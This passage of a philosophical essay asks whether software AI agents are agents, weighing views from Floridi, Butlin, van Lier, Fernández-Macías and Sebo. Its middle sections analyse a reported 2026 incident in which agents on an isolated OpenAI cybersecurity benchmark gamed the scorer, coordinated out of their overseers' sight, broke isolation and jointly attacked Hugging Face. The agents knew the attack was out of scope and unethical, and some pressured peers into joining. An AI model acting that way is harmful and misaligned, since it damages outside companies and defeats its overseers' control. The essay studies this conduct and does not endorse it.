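So the comparison with organisms doesn't refute the claim that programs fail to maintain themselves. But self-maintenance may have little to do with where a change originates. A person in a coma maintains her own body but may start very little around her. The AI agent doesn't maintain itself, yet it selected an edit that nobody else had selected. Self-maintenance is more relevant to whether the AI agent is an individual, and whether anything can go well or badly for it, than to whether the repair started with it.

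"Mimicry" is also slightly misleading. If a program imitates a programmer well enough that the shop charges the right tax, it has really repaired the fault, whereas a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet. Jaeger could reply that the repair is real but the owner made it, using the program as she might use a lawnmower. However, the owner didn't decide which line to delete, as someone pushing a lawnmower decides which grass to cut.

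Jaeger also argues that algorithms operate in a "small world" where every problem is well defined, while organisms have to work out what their problems are. The repair is weak evidence against this. The owner described only a symptom, but a program's files are about as well defined as any environment could be.

### Agency without intelligence

Wong (2025) complains that much of the literature assumes that artificial systems can act, and cites Luciano Floridi among others. But in a passage that van Lier quotes, Floridi and J. W. Sanders define an agent, as opposed to a patient, as something that "initiates a transformation, produces an effect or exerts power" on its environment.

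Floridi has more recently claimed that AI has separated successful action from intelligence. He would rather ask what kind of agents AI systems are than whether they really think, according to Moritz College of Law's announcement of one of his talks, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*. According to *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), he now uses the term "Artificial Agency" for a type of agency distinct from biological purposefulness, mechanical determinism and human intention.

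This lets us describe what the AI agent did to the shop's program without first settling whether it understood tax. But van Lier objects that the original definition is too broad. Floridi and Sanders themselves say it makes "no difference between Jan and an earthquake", where Jan is a human being. Van Lier argues that "agent" then means no more than "cause" or "force", so all the information comes from adjectives such as "moral" or "intelligence-free".

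That is a fair criticism of the definition she quotes. However, *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* reports that Floridi and Sanders also require an artificial agent to interact with its environment, operate without direct outside control, and be able to learn from past interactions. These requirements exclude an earthquake and the script that deletes the invoice line, because neither learns. The AI agent learns within a run, at least in the sense that a failed test changes what it tries next.

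Under this definition, the AI agent in the repair is first the owner's patient, because her instruction acts on it, and then an agent in relation to the shop's files. "Agency without intelligence" can describe the second relationship without implying anything about who started the run.

Van Lier wants a narrower sense of "agent", in which some things are *up to* the agent, the same phrase Richard Taylor used to deny that acid acts. She discusses self-driving laboratories, where an AI system proposes hypotheses and designs experiments that robots carry out. Such a laboratory seems autonomous compared with a machine that only mixes chemicals. But its equipment and training limit what it can do, and people have often decided in advance how it will design experiments, so she allows that we might equally call it highly automated.

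*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) treats the narrower sense as a threshold. An agent's actions and goals must depend on its surroundings, the range of things it can do, and what it has learned and achieved as an individual. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil give the example of a cat that has taken to pushing things off tables. They concluded that the language models of the time were not yet agents, but that a system with a usable record of its own past might become one. The shop's AI agent would be closer to the threshold if it remembered earlier repairs than if it started each job afresh.

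Their account doesn't provide a definition of agency that includes bacteria, because they hold that single-celled organisms respond according to their kind and not their individual experience. If they are right, a program with a good memory could become an agent before a bacterium did.

### How the model learned to act

Butlin distinguishes agents from other systems by how they learned to behave as they do. In *supervised learning*, a system receives an input, produces an output and is then given the correct one. AlexNet learned to label photographs this way. In *reinforcement learning*, a system's output affects what it encounters next, and it receives rewards but is not given the correct output. Butlin argues that, of the two, only reinforcement learning makes a system an agent, because only there does the system learn to do things for the sake of their consequences.

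One such method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate, Q, of how much reward will eventually follow from each action in each situation. After every action, it adjusts the estimate for that action in the direction of this error:

error = R + γQ(next) − Q(now)

R is the immediate reward, Q(now) is the old estimate for the action, and Q(next) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose running the shop's tests earns no reward but reveals which line to delete, and deleting that line has an estimated value of 10. If γ is 0.9 and the old estimate for running the tests was 0, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The estimate goes up, so the system becomes more likely to run the tests, even though they repair nothing.

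Language models' initial training is much closer to supervised learning. They predict the next piece of an existing text and then receive the actual one, so during this training their outputs don't affect what they see next. Butlin concluded in 2022 that models with only this training aren't agents, even when people use them to write long texts. But if developers also let a model attempt whole repairs and reward it when the tests pass, it can learn to run tests because doing so leads to success. This seems to meet Butlin's conditions, which allow not only Q-learning but also methods that record the total reward following each action.

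Butlin counts a system as an agent even if it can no longer learn, provided that the right kind of learning explains what it does. This avoids the adaptation test's problem with models whose weights no longer change. His account is less suited to bacteria. Although he mentions selection as another possible source of goals, his definition requires learning, so it would exclude a bacterium whose responses were entirely inherited.

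Butlin's view also implies that a second model, trained by supervised learning to copy everything the first one does, isn't an agent. The copy learned each step as the correct answer and not for what the step would achieve. If both models repaired the shop's program with the same searches, tests and edits, the owner couldn't tell which was the agent by watching them work.

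## Judging whether assigned goals rule out agency

The software AI agent chose the edit that repaired the online shop's program, but the owner had decided that customers should stop paying tax twice. Some writers argue that a program whose goals always come from people is an instrument, not an agent, however much it works out for itself.

### The argument from assigned goals

Enrique Fernández-Macías, who studies work and technology at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines agency as "the capacity to originate own goals" in *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, a September 2026 article in Social Europe. His simple test is whether something can refuse a task on the basis of its own values or interests. He thinks AI agents can't, because they always follow goals that people have defined.

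The definition comes from Fernández-Macías's paper on automation, *Can machines replace human workers?* (2026). The paper divides human work into an operational part, the steps that someone can specify in advance, and an agentic part, which includes interpreting situations, exercising judgement and adapting. He holds that machines can take over only the operational part. The shop's AI agent seems to do some of the agentic part too, since it interpreted a vague complaint and changed its approach when a test failed. He answers that this agency is simulated, and that a system with real agency could refuse and resist, as workers can. His argument therefore depends much more on whether AI agents can refuse than on what they can do when they comply.

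*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) also argues that AI systems behave deterministically, and that where their results vary, as ChatGPT's do, developers chose to build in the randomness. But determinism alone is little evidence against agency, since the standard theory of action doesn't require a first cause. The harder objection to answer is that a person's desires are her own, while the AI system's "intentions" come from outside.

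In one common use of "agent", though, the goal *should* be someone else's. An estate agent sells a house because her client wants to sell it. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) calls this sense "agent-for". Fernández-Macías could easily accept it, since an estate agent can turn a client away and has her own reasons for taking the job, such as the commission. But the example does show that an assigned goal isn't enough to rule out agency.

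### Originating a goal and originating a change

Step 1 of the argument about agency required only the capacity to originate change, which is a weaker requirement than originating goals. Suppose a manufacturer hires a translator to put a dishwasher manual into Finnish. She has no interest in dishwashers, and her goal comes from the manufacturer, but she originates the Finnish wording because she decides how to phrase every sentence.

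A bacterium does not meet the stronger requirement. It swims towards sugar, but it has never set itself the goal of finding food. Even if self-maintenance makes this goal the bacterium's own, it doesn't follow that the bacterium originated it, and the bacterium can't refuse it. Fernández-Macías can accept this result because he is writing about work. But anyone who uses his definition to exclude software AI agents must also exclude bacteria, and so must give up step 2.

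People also don't fully meet the requirement that agents originate their own goals. A woman who eats because she is hungry didn't originate her hunger, and her ambition to become a doctor may have come from her parents. If a goal counts as hers only when nothing outside her gave it to her, she may have no goals of her own. The requirement is more plausible if it concerns what an agent can do with its goals, such as question them or give them up.

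| Test case | Where its goal comes from | Whether it can give the goal up |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | whoever set the dial | no |
| Bacterium | evolution and its own self-maintenance | no |
| Scheduled script | its author | no |
| Software AI agent | the instruction, and tendencies from training | disputed |
| Person | biology, upbringing, other people and reflection | often |

On this reading, the bacterium belongs with the thermostat and the script, although its goal has a different source. The AI agent's classification depends on what such programs do when their instructions give them a reason to stop. One recent incident provides unusually detailed evidence about that.

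### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. It intended each agent to work alone, without access to the internet. OpenAI had mistakenly set up some of the tasks so that they were impossible. Fernández-Macías puts the share at 30 to 40 per cent.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that many agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and found a way to communicate with each other. Roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI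 models and datasets.

Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. They had worked out within hours how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got those answers. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

It is harder to say how many agents declined. Fernández-Macías writes that around 1,200 hacked into Hugging Face and that a minority refused. The first figure is too high because it counts everyone who used the message board. The other 500 didn't all refuse, since many had presumably finished before the attack began. More usefully, Wijk and colleagues report that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. At most 53 did not, and some of those may have run out of time or been busy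 with something else. So refusals were rare, probably a few dozen at most in that group.

### Obedience or sub-goals

Fernández-Macías interprets the incident as obedience. The agents stayed focused on goals people had given them, even though many tasks were absurd. He argues that real agents would have questioned the tasks and would "simply have tried to break their containment in order to be free".

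This assumes that anything with goals of its own would want to be free. A novelist who locks herself in a hotel room to finish a book has goals of her own but doesn't want to leave. The agents might have had some goal other than freedom, or none, and we can't tell which from the fact that they didn't escape just to be free.

Anyone who defends the obedience reading also needs to say what the agents were obeying. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". If the assigned goal was to solve the task as OpenAI had specified, the agents abandoned it, and if it was to help OpenAI measure their abilities, they worked against it. They were obedient only if the goal was to get a passing score by any means, which nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted.

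They probably acquired that goal in training. Fernández-Macías says that training had reinforced the hacking and the coordination, and that the agents rebuilt both from scratch after OpenAI wiped their channels. People caused this tendency without assigning it. A father who flinches at every dog may give his daughter a fear of dogs without meaning to. "The goals of AI systems come from people" is true of such tendencies only in the sense that the girl's fear comes from her father.

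On the rival reading, the agents originated goals because they set themselves many that nobody had assigned, such as finding out how the scorer worked, getting into Hugging Face and recruiting others. These are *sub-goals*, goals adopted as a means to another goal. A chess computer has them too. It may trap the queen on move 20 because that helps it win, though nobody told it to. Sub-goals are good evidence that the agents chose their own means, as the AI agent did when it repaired the shop's program, but they don't show that the agents had ends of their own.

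Some of what the agents did is harder to explain as a means to passing their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that risked failing to gather information for other agents. Many of them had little to lose, because they were nearly out of time or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. But one agent set up an experiment that could benefit only the others, since its own run would end before any result arrived. The investigators paraphrase it as reasoning that this would be altruistic. Another agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run early, but agreed after other agents pressed it to.

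A sub-goal that stops serving the goal above it is no longer just a sub-goal. If these agents' only goal had been to pass their own tasks, it would have been a mistake to run an experiment that put those tasks at risk for no benefit. The experiments make more sense if the agents also had some tendency to help each other. But the evidence is mixed, because the agent that first thought of these experiments deleted its own after judging that the benefit was too small to justify the risk to its task.

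Fernández-Macías replies that the models had been trained to coordinate and help each other, and that systems like these routinely start and end copies of themselves. He considers "sacrifice" just a human word that the systems have learned to use. That is a reasonable explanation of where the tendency came from. But if training led the agents to help each other even when this set back their own task, they weren't "wholly focused" on the goals OpenAI had given them.

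People did not assign all the agents' tasks. One agent handed out work to hundreds of others, some of which passed parts of it on. Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received assignments that led back to this one. For those nine, some of the assigned goals came from another program. Fernández-Macías could still trace these goals back to the benchmark that OpenAI had set, but only through many steps, and no person had approved any step after the first.

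Fernández-Macías compares the incident to Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI with the goal of making paperclips that turns all the matter on Earth into them. He says that this AI would also lack agency and would only be a very dangerous instrument. This is consistent with his definition, but it shows how far the definition is from the ordinary idea of an instrument. An instrument usually has a user, and by then the AI would have none.

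### What a refusal would show

A machine can refuse an order without having originated any of its goals. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) gives the example of a guide robot that should disobey if a visually impaired person tells it to cross a road when a car is coming. It disobeys because its designers gave it a lasting mission to keep the person safe, and that mission takes priority over the person's instructions.

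Fernández-Macías would not count this as the right kind of refusal, because the robot's values aren't its own. But then we can't use the test to find out whether something has values of its own, since we must already know that to apply it. A refusal that came from training would fail for the same reason as the robot's. It is difficult to see what an AI agent could do to pass.

Compliance doesn't rule out agency either, as he recognises, because we still regard people who carry out absurd or harmful orders as agents. He says agency depends on being able to refuse. In his view, people who comply have to overcome something, such as their judgement or discomfort, whereas AI systems have "nothing to overcome".

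The agents' written reasoning seems to count against this. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined anyway because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". A sceptic can answer that a model's written reasoning doesn't always show what caused its choice, and that a model may produce the word "unethical" because people usually do when they discuss hacking. Both are possible. But a sceptic who dismisses this reasoning can't then use what the agents wrote about the scorer as proof that they were only serving their task.

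### Whether the refusals were chance

Fernández-Macías replies that the agents' refusals were "just statistical variation" and not a position held on principle, because the same models refused in some runs and joined in others.

The observation doesn't establish this, because the agents had different tasks, had read different messages and had different amounts of time left. There was also more than one model, although Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, estimates that an internal OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for only about 5 per cent. Similarly, if a doctor prescribes a drug to one patient and refuses it to another, we look for a difference between the patients before attributing the different decisions to chance.

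Even if chance decided which runs ended in refusal, something else has to explain the rate of refusal. A loaded die lands unpredictably, but its loading is a lasting feature. A model that refuses 5 per cent of the time may likewise have a weak but stable disposition to refuse.

Researchers could test whether ownership affected the decision by rerunning the model many times from the moment just before an agent joined or declined. Suppose they ran it 1,000 times with the real situation, in which the target belonged to an outside company, and 1,000 times with a version in which the target was a copy that OpenAI had set up for the test. If ownership made no difference and the refusal rate was around 2.6 per cent, the two counts of refusals would rarely differ by more than about 14. A result of 50 refusals against 2 would show that the model was responding to who owned the target.

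They would also need to change things that shouldn't matter, such as the agents' names or the order of the messages. If those changes affected the refusal rate just as much, Fernández-Macías would have a good case.

Another check is whether an agent that has refused a request keeps refusing it. If each refusal were an independent 5 per cent chance, an agent given the same request five times would refuse every time in only about 3 runs in 10 million, so persistent refusal would be strong evidence against pure chance. The first refusal probably does make the next one more likely, because it stays in the agent's accumulated text. But that text is also the agent's only record of what it has done, so it is hard to see where else it could maintain a position.

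The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, so someone could at least start by comparing the agents that declined with similar agents that joined. These results could show that a model had reasons for refusing, contrary to the "statistical variation" explanation, but not that those reasons were its *own* in the sense Fernández-Macías requires.

### Preferences that nobody put in the prompt

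The same approach applies to preferences in general. If a model keeps favouring one outcome when its instructions give it no reason to, the instructions can't be the only source of its goals. The agents' inclination to help each other may be an example. Hundreds of them cooperated, although their tasks presumably gave them no reason to, since OpenAI had meant to isolate them.

The incident isn't a clean test of this, because the agents influenced each other, and some put considerable pressure on others to give up their own runs. An inclination that appears only after dozens of messages asking for help may be a response to that pressure rather than a preference of the model's. A better test would give isolated copies of the model a chance to help an unfamiliar program, with nobody urging them to, and vary how much helping would set back their own tasks.

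We also need to test whether a model's preferences are stable. Suppose we let it choose between ten tasks, two at a time, until it has compared every pair. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, those three choices form a circle. There are 120 groups of three among ten tasks, and a model that chose at random would produce circles in about 30 of them. A model with stable preferences would produce very few. We would have to present each pair in both orders, since a model that always picked the first option would look decisive without preferring any task.

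A model that passed would still have got its preferences from training, so the result wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks a goal must have no outside source. But it would undermine the narrower claim that AI agents have only the goals in their instructions. It would also show that an assigned goal can conflict with something in the model, whereas Fernández-Macías says these systems have nothing for it to conflict with.

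### Making a goal one's own

A goal can come from someone else and still belong to the person who pursues it. A woman might take over her mother's campaign to save a library. At first she does it as a favour, but the goal becomes her own once she would carry on even if her mother lost interest.

This affects how we should understand a similar argument that Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, a philosopher at McGill University, made in May 2026 at a symposium held by IVADO, a Canadian AI research consortium. According to *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), he divided agency into interactivity, adaptability and self-directedness. He granted that AI agents have the first two but argued that they lack the third, because agency means pursuing one's own ends and their goals are "externally assigned rather than self-generated".

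The campaigner's ends are her own but not self-generated, so an end can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. If ends only have to be one's own, we need some sign that an agent has taken over an assigned goal. One sign is that it would keep pursuing the goal after whoever assigned it had stopped wanting it to. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did something like this, since they pursued a passing score in ways they described as out of scope. Persistence isn't enough, because a lawnmower with a jammed switch also keeps going against its owner's wishes. But the agents looked for another route each time one failed, which makes them more like the campaigner than the lawnmower is. Unlike her, they showed little sign of asking whether the score was worth having.

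At the same symposium, Clémence Bergerot, who studies agency at Humboldt University in Berlin, drew a less definite conclusion. She applied the conditions of identity, asymmetry and normativity to reinforcement learning systems and found a rudimentary form of each. She concluded that these systems have agency, but only in a limited sense, because designers specify their goals and fix what they can do.

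Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, objected to treating agency as a single thing that a system has or lacks. He distinguished three levels:

- minimal agency: goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and adaptive autonomy
- intentional agency: beliefs, desires and intentions as well, so that the agent can represent the world and pursue the outcomes it prefers
- rational agency: also the ability to reflect on one's beliefs and desires and revise them for reasons

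Refusing a task because of one's values belongs to the second or third level of agency. A system that can't do this might still have minimal agency, as a bacterium does. So even if Fernández-Macías is right about refusal, he has shown only that AI agents lack the more demanding kinds of agency.

Sebo also warned against holding AI to stricter standards than people, whose biology and upbringing shape their goals. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects AI agency just because the goals came from outside. It is less effective against someone who asks whether the system can revise its goals, since people sometimes abandon what their parents taught them. Applying the same standard to AI agents would mean looking at how they treat their goals as well as where the goals came from. The agents in the incident questioned their assignments more than a thermostat could, but much less than most adults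 would. They questioned whether their tasks were possible, and a few apparently questioned whether the means were acceptable.

*Against Coercion* (2026) distinguishes being an agent from being a *free* agent, so a system that can't choose its goals could instead be described as an unfree agent. Its five criteria for a genuine digital agent include self-generated activity, self-preservation and some responsiveness to reasons, but not self-generated goals. A conscript who digs a trench to avoid prison is an agent, though hardly a free one. Fernández-Macías can reply that the conscript could refuse and accept the punishment. But if a man's upbringing had left him unable to refuse any order, we would be more inclined to call him unfree than to say that he never did anything.

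### Whether responsibility depends on the answer

Fernández-Macías concludes that the people who set AI systems' goals and operating conditions are always responsible for what the systems do. He sees this as another reason to deny that the systems are agents, because calling them agents would let their makers blame them. The worry is realistic. In *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack*, Hendrix (2026) reports that many observers thought OpenAI's first account of the incident tried to shift the blame from its executives and engineers to a "rogue" AI. *AI Narrative Breakdown* criticizes describing AI systems as independent agents in general for the same reason.

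But the fact that a description would suit a company is not evidence that it is false. One party's agency also doesn't excuse another party. If a waiter spills soup on a customer, the restaurant may have to pay for the cleaning even though the waiter is an agent. A dog's owner may likewise have to pay for a bite even if the dog decided to bite.

Denying that AI systems are agents doesn't settle who is responsible either. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that AI agents can hire people. Suppose a shopkeeper asks one to find out a rival's prices, and it hires a courier to collect a document that turns out to be stolen. The shopkeeper didn't ask for a theft, the courier didn't know about one, the program can't be liable, and the developer may never have heard of either shop. This gap in responsibility arises because the program chose the means, whether or not we call that agency.

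Legal liability might not depend on whose goals an AI agent pursues. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, considers the objection that penalties can't work on something with no desires or fears. It replies that an AI agent has goals at least in the sense that its complex behavior tends to bring about particular results, and the paper uses words like "want" only in that sense. If a penalty made those results harder to reach, the agent might well behave differently. That would be a reason to use penalties, but not a reason to think that the agent deserved them.

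Blame in the ordinary sense requires more than originating a change, or even having a stable preference. Sebo connects moral responsibility with intentional and rational agency, so whether an AI agent could share the blame depends on whether it can assess its goals and change them for good reasons.

Most of what we need to know about responsibility for the Hugging Face incident concerns people. OpenAI set some tasks that nobody could solve and ran the models with reduced safeguards. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that, by the company's own account, the behaviour first appeared more than two months earlier. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the guardrails OpenAI uses for its products would have detected the activity as unsafe. Hugging Face could rely on all of these facts to seek compensation, even if the models were no more agents than a thermostat is.
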